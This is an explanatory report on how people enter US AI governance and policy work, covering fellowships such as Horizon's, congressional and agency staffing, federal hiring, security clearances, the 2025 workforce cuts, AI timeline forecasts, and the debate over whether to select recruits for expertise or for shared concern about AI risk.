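# Building a Talent Pipeline for AI Governance and Policy Work

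## What an AI policy talent pipeline is and the shortage it answers

An AI policy talent pipeline is the sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs that lead people into public policy work on artificial intelligence. Charities, think tanks and universities each run parts of it, and nobody designed the whole. A person may go through several parts or only one. Those who go through it brief legislators, draft bills, write technical standards, administer export controls on chips, or do research that officials consult. Private donors pay for many of the American programmes, and much of the argument about those programmes concerns what the donors want.

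### Four routes in

The quickest way into AI policy work is an introductory course, which teaches outsiders roughly how AI systems work and what governments are trying to do about them. BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course takes six days full time, or longer alongside a job. *AI policy in the US government* recommends it and says former students have gone on to work at places including the research organisation RAND and the US government's AI testing centre. The guide is published by 80,000 Hours, a careers service with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its examples show that the move is possible, but not how many former students make it.

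People can also enter the field by doing research at think tanks, either in a junior staff post or on a research fellowship, a programme of a few months in which each participant completes one supervised policy project. In Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the prospectus of a now-closed programme, junior fellows at think tanks assist on existing projects, write short pieces and organise workshops, while more experienced fellows may lead a project and brief policymakers.

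A talent pipeline usually places people in government through a policy fellowship, a paid post of fixed length, typically one or two years. An outside body often pays the salary. The congressional office, agency or think tank where the fellow works, called the host office, directs the work.

The remaining route is for people who already hold responsible posts and lack only knowledge of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The free-market R Street Institute teaches serving congressional staff in a six-week course, which its *Congressional Fellowship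 in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* describes as nonpartisan and "market-oriented". The word "fellowship" can confuse newcomers because it can mean either six weeks of seminars for people who already have jobs or a full-time job.

### Where the United States makes AI policy

Most congressional staff work in personal offices, each serving one member of Congress on every subject that member deals with. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* repeats a common description of these offices as 535 small businesses, each with its own culture. Interns spend much of their time answering phones. Legislative aides get a very wide portfolio early on, which includes AI. Strong performers can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, but starting pay is poor and staff work sixty hours or more a week when Congress is in session.

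Committee staff serve a committee and specialise in the subjects it covers. Every bill has to pass through a committee, which amends it and decides whether it advances, so these staff tend to do more of the drafting. Important committees for AI include Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and House Science. 80,000 Hours adds the appropriations committees, which people often overlook even though they control the agencies' budgets. Committee jobs are harder to get, and a common path is to start in the office of a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later. A fellow may work in either kind of office and does much the same work as the regular staff there: research, drafting, preparing for hearings, and winning support from other offices.

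Federal agencies turn laws and presidential orders into working rules. In the Department of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates American and foreign AI models. New fellows at agencies do research and analysis, edit policy documents, brief superiors and coordinate with other offices. A fellowship also lets a candidate avoid much of the ordinary federal hiring process, which is slow and opaque. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-ranking civil service job, because promotion to a post with any influence takes so long.

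Hardly anyone begins a policy career in the White House. The Executive Office of the President has about 2,000 staff in more than twenty offices, and they oversee an executive branch of some three million people. The offices closest to AI are the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council and the Office of Management and Budget. People mostly reach them after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank. About a tenth of the staff are political appointees, whose jobs end no later than the end of the administration.

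Think tanks have no formal power, but they influence policy by getting ideas to the right official at the right moment and by supplying staff. A new administration fills many political posts from think tanks that share its outlook, and a junior researcher sometimes follows a boss who has won an appointment into government. State governments are another option, with less competition for jobs and authority over AI companies. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for mitigating catastrophic risks.

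As a rule of thumb for choosing among congressional jobs, 80,000 Hours favors the Senate over the House, committees over personal offices, and the majority over the minority. It adds that an office's culture and the particular role also matter greatly, and that the only good way to learn about them is to ask people who have worked there.

### The shortage

In October 2026, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative from Texas, was advertising for an AI fellow to join his personal staff in the next Congress. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is staffing up...* that no other House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran said that other offices assign AI questions to someone who also handles several other subjects.

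The finding covers only staff whom representatives hire directly, so it leaves out the Senate, the committees, and fellows who reach Congress through outside programmes. It is based on a reporter's inquiries, not a payroll count. Within those limits, there was one vacancy among all 435 representatives.

Technical knowledge usually reaches a member in two steps. Committee staff brief their committee's members, and each member's personal staff then interpret the briefing and adjust it to the member's priorities. How much a member receives depends partly on committee assignments. Moran sits on Ways and Means, which handles taxes, on Ethics, and on the select committee on China, which has technology staff but cannot send a bill to the floor. The new fellow is partly a way to make up for this. Access also depends on party. A 1970 law reserves a share of professional committee posts for the minority,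 but the majority hires most of these staff. The change of House control expected in January 2027 will therefore also change which party picks most of the few AI specialists.

House committees also have far fewer staff than they once did. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) puts the number at 2,233 in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023. Most of the drop came in a single year. Republicans won the House in 1994 after promising to cut committee staff by a third, and the number fell from 1,947 that year to 1,258 in 1995. These totals include staff working on every subject, so they reflect general capacity more than capacity for AI policy. Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist from 2020 to 2023, gives an example of what committee staff can do. When a House subcommittee investigated competition among Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook,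 its staff spent 16 months on the case, collected almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people.

Congress also closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in the 1990s. Founded in 1972, the office had produced about 750 reports for committees. A board of legislators, split equally between the parties, oversaw it, and by the end it cost $22 million a year. Since 2019, a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has taken over part of the work and grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was better than nothing but did not fully replace the office. Will (2026) reported in November, in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, that legislators from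 both parties are again trying to revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

Companies fill some of the gap by briefing staff on AI, in ways that suit the companies' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though Google and Meta also lobby on many issues besides AI.

Agencies have a related problem, centred on pay. Announcing a bill to speed up federal hiring of AI specialists, Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that private employers could hire faster and pay more, which left critical roles empty (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025). An older figure from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) puts the share of new North American AI PhDs who go into government below 1 percent. People often read too much into this widely cited figure, since most AI policy jobs require someone who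 can follow the technology and knows how a bill becomes law, not a doctorate in machine learning.

Government seems to be short of both suitable people and posts to put them in. The committee figures suggest a shortage of posts, since Congress abolished them and training more people won't restore them. The pay gap and slow hiring suggest a shortage of people. A fellowship with outside money finds the candidate and covers the salary, which eases both shortages until the fellowship ends. Kosar asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the best known of the AI fellowships, largely agrees. He told an interviewer in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution by themselves and that government needed the capacity permanently in-house.

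### How the programmes began

Outside organisations were sending technologists to Congress before AI was the reason to do so. TechCongress started in late 2015 inside New America, a Washington think tank. New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) introduced two fellows, John Costello and JC Cannon, who would serve for nine months. TechCongress says it has now sent 130 fellows, who have worked on issues including defence procurement, open data and the House investigation of the big technology firms.

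The AI programmes grew out of a hiring problem at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University, where Zwetsloot was helping to recruit staff in 2019. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting applicants who knew the technology very well but had no policy experience. They were risky to hire, and there was almost nowhere to send them for training. It was easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI.

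CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship, which Zwetsloot ran, and in January 2022 it provided $2,869,940 for the first class. Fifteen fellows started that summer, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to the Senate. One of those two, Max Katz, was an astrophysicist who came from the chipmaker Nvidia and joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich.

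Also in 2022, the project became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows for up to two years. It had more than 85 fellows and alumni by the summer of 2025. Newer programmes had started by then, some with different donors or politics, such as the courses at R Street and the Foundation for American Innovation.

### Two aims in one programme

Programmes in this field mix two purposes. One is to give government expertise it lacks, however government uses it. The other is to reduce catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control.

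Open Philanthropy's prospectus offered to help people gain experience of US policy work and test their fit for it. It also called the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology one of the organization's top priorities and sought applicants with an interest or expertise in them. Horizon, by contrast, describes itself only as a supplier of talent. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it takes no policy positions, leaves the agenda to fellows and their host offices, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

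Critics doubted that the two could be separated so cleanly. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) cited an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential risk would draw legislators away from bias, misinformation and other harms from existing systems. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows and had no financial motive, and Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not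 screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. The investigation established who funded the fellows and where they worked, but not that any fellow had changed a bill. Several host offices said that their fellows worked under senior staff or that the member made the decisions.

The suspicion has lasted anyway. A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, reported that some Horizon fellows had worked on policy related to effective altruism's goals, and that many effective altruists support controls on chip exports to China.

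The two aims often call for the same thing, a competent person in an office that had none. They conflict when a fellow studies the evidence, decides that the catastrophic risks are overblown, and advises a senator well on that basis. This would satisfy a donor who wanted to supply expertise, but probably not one who wanted to reduce the risk. Moran's post avoids some of this conflict because he already has his own legislation on AI incidents and is choosing the adviser himself. Most offices that take a fellow from an outside programme have no such settled view of AI, so it matters more to them which aim guided the people who chose the fellow.

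## Credentials, security clearances and how long a policy career takes

An office hiring its first AI adviser usually cannot judge how well a candidate understands AI, so it relies on degrees, earlier government work, a recommendation from someone it already trusts, and a short memo showing that the candidate can explain a hard subject to a busy reader. Ability is tested more directly in technical AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems themselves safer. Newcomers can start without anyone's permission and publish papers and code for other specialists to check.

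### Proof of ability, citizenship and pay

The Horizon Fellowship's selection process suggests what policy programmes look for. Binghamton University's notice to students, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, lists written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test for applicants to the 2027 class. Applicants need some expertise in their technology, which can come from coursework or deep self-study, but no policy experience. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work and no PhD. Fellows have at least three years of relevant work or a PhD, so the programme treats the two as roughly equivalent. A new senior grade is for people with twelve years or more.

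Government asks for research papers when it hires people to test AI models. In early 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre advertised for a specialist in biological AI. The advertisement, as reposted by FreshGovJobs, asked for a year of specialised research experience, such as scientific publications, and at the higher grade for highly cited papers or influential benchmarks or models. It also limited the résumé to two pages. CSET's hiring trouble in 2019 suggests that a publication list helps less for advisory posts.

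Citizenship rules exclude more people from government work than from technical research. Applicants for most federal jobs must be US citizens (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*, 2025), and the testing centre requires citizenship for all its employees. Companies, universities and think tanks can hire anyone with the right to work in the country, so foreigners can start in Washington more easily at a think tank than in government. Other governments have their own nationality rules.

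Policy work also limits where people can live. Horizon's posts are all in Washington, and the testing centre expects staff to come in to an office there or in San Francisco. Technical researchers can choose among more cities, and some work remotely.

Horizon's base pay for 2027 is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. A year earlier it offered fellows the equivalent of $113,000. Private AI companies often pay technical staff much more. Junior congressional staff earn much less, so a fellow may have to take a pay cut to accept a permanent job with their host office.

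Technical safety research and policy work differ most in how soon a newcomer can be useful. Someone who can already program may produce a small but useful piece of safety research within months. A policy newcomer may write a good memo just as quickly, but it has little effect until an official reads it, and how soon the newcomer can get a job close to that official depends on the government's schedule.

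### From vacancy to first day

About 1.2 million federal employees hold posts in the competitive service, the part of the civil service that hires through open competition. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency filling a post first lists the tasks and the skills they require, or confirms an existing list. It then advertises the post on USAJOBS, the government's jobs website. When applications close, human resources staff check who is legally eligible, then who is qualified, and rank those who remain. They refer the top-ranked candidates to the hiring official, who interviews some of them and makes an offer.

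For years, most agencies ranked applicants by a self-rating questionnaire, often scored from one to five. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) found that 90 per cent of openly advertised competitions used only this kind of questionnaire and a résumé check by human resources staff. An expert who gave themselves modest scores could be screened out before anyone who understood the work had read the application.

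In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a Merit Hiring Plan that stopped agencies from ranking applicants by their self-assigned scores. Each competition must now include at least one technical or alternative assessment. Agencies set a pass mark and send the hiring official everyone who clears it. This should help people who know AI well, if agencies can write good tests. The plan also added four essay questions to applications for all but the lowest grades. One asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, which is awkward for candidates who disagree with the administration about AI.

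In fiscal year 2024, the last before the 2025 cuts, hiring took an average of 101 days across the government, according to OPM data cited by MeriTalk. OPM's plan set a target of under 80 days. The Federation of American Scientists divides the 101 days into 55 from the manager's request to the accepted offer and 46 from then to the first day at work, so nearly half the wait comes after the candidate accepts. The inspector general of the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the agency took about 103 days to fill its most critical kinds of post, against internal targets of 98 or 101 days depending on how it reviewed applications.

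The average hiring time for filled posts understates how long a job search takes, because most people apply many times. Direct hire lets agencies skip the ranking stage in occupations where candidates are scarce, and the testing centre used it to advertise for technical staff on USAJOBS. But about a quarter of hiring managers in 2024 did not know what hiring flexibilities they had, so a candidate with a friendly contact in an agency might bring up direct hire themselves.

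### Security clearances

A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. The two levels that matter for most AI work are Secret, for information whose release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret, for information whose release could cause exceptionally grave damage. Much intelligence material requires a further approval beyond Top Secret. About 3.7 million people had clearances in 2023, about 1.26 million of them at Top Secret, according to *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, from the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net.

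A federal agency or approved contractor has to sponsor a security clearance application for a particular job, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, so a student cannot get a clearance in advance. The candidate fills in a long form on their background, including past addresses, jobs, relatives and foreign travel. Investigators check records and interview people who know the candidate, and an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance.

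The adjudicator works from guidelines, in force since June 2017, that list thirteen areas of concern. Foreign contacts are likely to come up for anyone from AI research, where co-authors, flatmates and spouses are often citizens of other countries. These contacts do not disqualify a candidate in themselves, but adjudicators ask whether a foreign government could use the relationship to apply pressure, so the country and the closeness of the tie both matter. Adjudicators apply federal drug law, so marijuana use counts even in the many states that permit it. Current illegal drug use rules a person out, but use some years ago often does not. Unpaid debts and unfiled tax returns are more of a concern than a student loan in good order. Lying about any of this on the form is a separate ground for refusal, and a candidate can be refused for it even if the original problem was minor.

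Published processing times vary widely because they cover different people and different parts of the process. ClearanceJobs, another recruitment site, reports 2026 averages for defence contractors from first paperwork to final decision. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* takes its figures from official reports covering the whole government. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, gives the time for the investigation alone and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

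| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, start to finish | 197 days | 243 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government, start to finish | 92 days (first published as 104) | 205 days | Jones |
| Investigation only, fastest 90 per cent | 40 days | 60 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Government goal, start to finish | 40 days | 75 days | USFCR |

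The whole-government row is the nearest match for a future fellow, but it probably makes the process look faster than it is. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) notes that these averages include a very large number of military recruits, so they differ from the contractor figures. The underlying records are also poor. *What DCSA Actually Does*, from ClearedJobs.Net, cites a December 2025 audit that found 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate. Six to eight months is a sensible allowance for a Top Secret clearance.

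Investigations have become much faster since 2024. At the Top Secret level, they took up to 157 days then and take 60 now by the same measure. For contractors, the longest stage is now adjudication, which takes 126 days for Top Secret, compared with 97 for the investigation. The number of pending investigations is rising again, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Candidates can avoid some delay by filling in the form carefully. In early 2026, officials sent back 3.4 per cent of applications at the first stage, which delayed each by an average of 12.5 days.

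The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of new staff can start work in the meantime on a preliminary decision, based on fingerprints and quick record checks, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work does not by itself give them access to classified material, so they may spend months on the unclassified part of the job.

An AI post needs a clearance if its holder has to read classified material. Work at the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council generally requires one, as do many posts at the Department of War (formerly Defense) and on the congressional committees that oversee defence and intelligence. Think tank research usually does not, nor does most work in a member's personal office. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists citizenship as a general condition of employment at the testing centre, but not a clearance. Several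 of the centre's teams work on national security, though, so applicants may want to ask about each post. Recruits who already hold a clearance can skip much of the wait.

### Entry routes after the 2025 cuts

On the day he took office in January 2025, President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring, and he later extended the freeze to mid-October. In February, he ordered agencies to plan on hiring no more than one person for every four who left. When the freeze ended, he ordered each agency to set up a committee to approve every vacancy it wanted to fill. The freeze exempted national security posts, including some AI jobs.

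GAO, Congress's audit agency, collected workforce figures directly from the large agencies. Its summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*, reports that nearly 378,000 people left 22 agencies during 2025, about 127,000 joined, and the workforce shrank by more than 11 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported similar totals for the government and put the fall in hiring at 55 per cent. Most of those who left resigned or retired, but thousands were probationary employees with less than a year in their posts, a group that would include a talent pipeline's newest recruits.

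Some feared that the cuts would also change the politics of the civil service by driving out Democrats. To test this, Fenizia and Makridis (2026), in *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, compared changes in outcomes for federal workers after the reforms with those in a comparison group. Engagement and job satisfaction fell and stayed down, mostly among Democrats and independents, but they found no partisan difference in who left. Low morale is still a problem for newcomers, who depend on colleagues having the time and patience to teach them.

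The administration also closed the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which for decades had brought people with advanced degrees into agencies. Elizabeth Linos, who studies public sector hiring at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that such programmes replace dozens of confusing applications with a single clear one, and she found that they raised the share of participants who went on to work in government. She also expects the closure to put off applicants for years by making government look like an unreliable employer. For people interested in AI policy, privately funded fellowships now make up a larger share of the remaining options.

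By mid-2026 the government was recruiting again, using student job websites, shared vacancy notices and technology recruiting programmes, as the Biden administration had (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). In August OPM set a goal that at least 33 per cent of outside hires should be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Students may be harder to persuade. In November the head of OPM and the transportation secretary pitched federal careers at Texas Christian University, an effort that Newhouse (2026), in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*, contrasted with the administration's own cuts.

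The testing centre is the most obvious federal employer for someone who understands AI models, but at the end of September 2026 its parent institute, NIST, listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. That month the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. One of the teams, Applied Systems, still takes part in a research associateship run by the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August. In late 2025 the centre also invited readers of NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* to consider guest researcher arrangements, but these may no longer be open because of the hiring pause.

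According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has lost staff. Its director was dismissed within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and there has been no permanent head since. Former officials said the staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. A candidate who wants to do independent evaluations would want the centre's relationship with the White House settled before accepting a job.

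Candidates therefore have fewer direct routes into agencies in late 2026 than they did in 2024, and more depends on their experience. A recent graduate can try the early-career vacancies that OPM is promoting, or a think tank. Congressional offices hire their own staff outside the civil service process, and many will have vacancies when the new Congress begins in January. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship places people who already have government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Its 2026 deadline was 22 July.

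### Is there time?

Applications for the 2027 Horizon fellowship class closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Training runs part time and online from January to March 2027, so that fellows can keep their jobs, and ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May, fellows approach possible host offices, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. They start work in the summer, about ten months after applying. The first term lasts a year and can be renewed once, so the fellowship ends in mid-2028 or mid-2029.

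A clearance could take up much of the first term. If a host agency started the paperwork on 1 June 2027 and the clearance took the 205-day average for Top Secret, the fellow would be cleared just before Christmas, about halfway through the first year. Anyone who first took an interest in December 2026 has missed this class. Horizon's last two deadlines fell at the end of August, and on the same calendar the next class would start in mid-2028 and could run until mid-2030.

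Some forecasters expect AI to have changed a great deal by then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

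Their methods put the first milestone at different points in the fellow's calendar. The group's main model, adjusted to fit the latest evidence, has a median of February 2027, when the fellow would be in online training. A simpler projection from recent progress gives July or September, around the first day at work. Another projection, based on how much AI developers say the technology speeds up their own work, gives mid-2028, when the first term ends.

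An estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, influenced these forecasts the most. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance. This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it also shows how far off the model can be, and Lifland and colleagues write that they could not firmly establish why it was wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which was earlier and more cautious, put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 per cent.

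The case against slow routes follows from the November forecasts. If the most important decisions concern the first AI systems that can replace human researchers, and those systems arrive in 2027, a fellow who starts that summer will be too junior to affect the decisions and may not be cleared to read the relevant briefings. Gaining real influence usually takes several more years. On this view, a donor should fund people who can be useful within weeks, and someone early in their career should look for a faster way to contribute.

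Supporters of the slower programmes can reply that governments will need competent staff whenever the decisive choices are made. After a powerful system arrives, officials would still have to decide who may use it, what may be exported and how to check that companies and other countries keep their promises. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, or at least a much slower pace, and ideally an international agreement. Governments would need staff to draft such an agreement and enforce it for years, and if it worked, the forecast dates would move later. Even without an agreement, their figures imply a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI does not surpass experts across the board until 2028 or later, when a fellow from the 2027 class would have at least six months' experience.

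This is a good argument against closing the slow programmes, but a weaker one for putting new money into them. Governments may need staff at any date, but if they might need them in 2027, an experienced lawyer who can start next month is worth more than a promising graduate who can start next summer. AI that beats experts at nearly everything would also do much of the research and drafting that junior fellows now do, leaving them the work that requires a trusted and accountable person. It is hard to say how much such a person could add, and this may be the assumption on which the two sides disagree most.

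A funder who gives the November forecasts even moderate weight should keep existing classes going and put additional money into faster placements. A newcomer in December 2026 has a simpler choice because the next Horizon class is probably eighteen months away. Applying now to congressional offices and think tanks has little downside, and a job there would strengthen a later fellowship application.

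## Choosing recruits: subject expertise or shared views on AI risk

A fellowship with one place left might have to choose between a chip engineer who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated and a less qualified graduate who has worried about it for years. A donor who only wants government to know more about AI can easily choose the engineer. The choice is harder for a donor who wants to reduce catastrophic AI risk, because the graduate seems more likely to work on the problem, but policymakers seem more likely to listen to the engineer. Most applicants have some expertise and some concern about AI risk, so in practice the dispute is about how much weight to give shared concern.

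Applicants may think catastrophic risk from AI is worth studying without thinking a catastrophe is likely, and may think one is likely without supporting licences for AI developers or any other particular policy. Programmes that ask about outlook mostly ask whether applicants are interested in the risk, but critics suspect them of selecting people who believe a catastrophe is likely or who favour a particular policy.

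### The case for selecting on concern

Fellows have some say over what they work on. A congressional aide who covers a dozen subjects decides which report to read first and which problem to raise with the member, and no supervisor checks every decision. Fellows make their biggest choice before the job starts, when they choose an office. Horizon's fellows decide which host offices to approach, and most get several offers, according to the notice posted by Binghamton University. A fellow who worries about losing control of AI can pick an office that works on that risk.

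Priorities may also be hard to teach. In its first call for fellows, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021), Open Philanthropy said selectors would weigh "fit" and soft skills more heavily than knowledge, because training can easily cover how congressional committees work, while personality and communication skills are harder to change. Supporters of selecting for concern about AI risk can extend this argument to priorities, since ten weeks of evening classes probably won't persuade a sceptic to spend a career on preventing AI catastrophe. That is plausible but less certain than the original point, because people do change their minds about AI risk, in both directions, once they study it.

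Some recruits also drift to other subjects. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotech research in Russia. One helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. This was useful public service, but a donor who had paid for work on catastrophic AI risk would consider much of it outside that purpose.

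### The case for selecting on expertise

Host offices want people with visible qualifications. In the 2021 question-and-answer session *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organisers said they required a degree for junior think tank posts mainly because hosts tend to value traditional credentials. Irwin reported that Representative Moran's advertisement for an AI fellow asks for expertise in AI, policy research or national security.

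Selecting on expertise also gives a programme a larger pool of candidates, which can include doctors, historians and engineers who have never taken part in the debate about AI catastrophe. It gives some protection against groupthink too, because fellows who have read the same essays and trust the same forecasters will tend to make the same mistakes. If those fellows work in different offices, a senator's aide who consults several of them may hear the same mistake from each and take it for agreement among independent experts.

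Legitimacy matters more when outside funders pay public staff. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that there should be full disclosure of where such fellows come from. Disclosure is easier for a programme that selects on expertise, because it can tell a host office exactly why it chose someone.

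Fellowships in other fields commonly choose fellows for their commitment to a mission. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Health Policy Fellows' *Selection Criteria* include an applicant's potential to improve "health, equity, and well-being in the nation". But people who disagree about health policy still agree that illness exists, whereas officials disagree about whether catastrophic AI risk is real. A programme that selects for concern about that risk is therefore taking a side on a factual question that the host office may want its adviser to examine.

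### What programmes ask for, and what the record shows

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it does not screen prospective fellows for ideological alignment, and that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. Its current criteria are consistent with this, as they include only expertise and a wish to work on hard problems in technology policy. Zwetsloot has also listed humility and a willingness to live on a public salary.

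The programme that Horizon grew out of had different criteria. In 2021 Open Philanthropy listed three criteria besides the right level of seniority, and the first was "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist interests, meaning its concern for effects on the far future. The application form included a question about how the applicant's interests and plans aligned with the funder's goals on the societal impacts of technology. When asked how the scheme differed from older ones such as TechCongress, Open Philanthropy said it was particularly excited to support people who shared its focus on long-term implications.

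*Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022) softened the wording a year later. It dropped the word "longtermist", but the first criterion was still alignment with the funder's priorities, now described as "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". The 2022 application also replaced the separate statement of motivation with short answers about motives and experience.

In 2023, spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that neither organisation screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Horizon's published criteria don't contradict this. For Open Philanthropy's own first two rounds, the claim is true only if "alignment" is read narrowly, as a test of what applicants cared about rather than what they believed. An applicant in 2021 who thought catastrophic risk was nonsense would have struggled to write the statement honestly.

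Two think tanks that run three-month research fellowships fall between these positions. The *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists a "serious interest" in a career helping the world through the transition to advanced AI under team fit. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding AI's consequences. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* also describes interest and fluency in the institute's own topics, which include chip export controls and AI-enabled cyberattacks, as a key part of selection. A sceptic could get into either programme, but only if they had read much of the literature on AI risk.

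| Programme | What it asks about outlook | Published steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Alignment with its longtermist interests | CV, personal statement, essay on a policy idea, statement of motivation |
| Horizon, 2027 | A wish to work in public service | Written questions, interviews, references, paid work test |
| GovAI, winter 2027 | Serious interest in a career on advanced AI | Written application, reasoning test, paid work test, interview, references |
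| IAPS, spring 2027 | Interest and fluency in its topics | Written application, written task, recorded interview, live interview |

A programme can also openly recruit for a particular outlook. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* is for conservative policy professionals. It also asks for judgement and an ability to engage seriously with competing views, but it doesn't require any particular belief about AI catastrophe.

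Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39 per cent). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so the filings can't be used to check what Horizon says about its donors' politics. An effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". University careers offices advertise the fellowship too, but a programme that never asks about beliefs can still end up with a cohort worried about AI risk if people with that worry are the most likely to hear of it and apply.

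The fellows seem to be a mixed group. Even in the first class, which Open Philanthropy chose under its 2021 criteria, one fellow went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works mainly on civil liberties. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. That source is anonymous and friendly to Horizon, but some fellows have also published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI.

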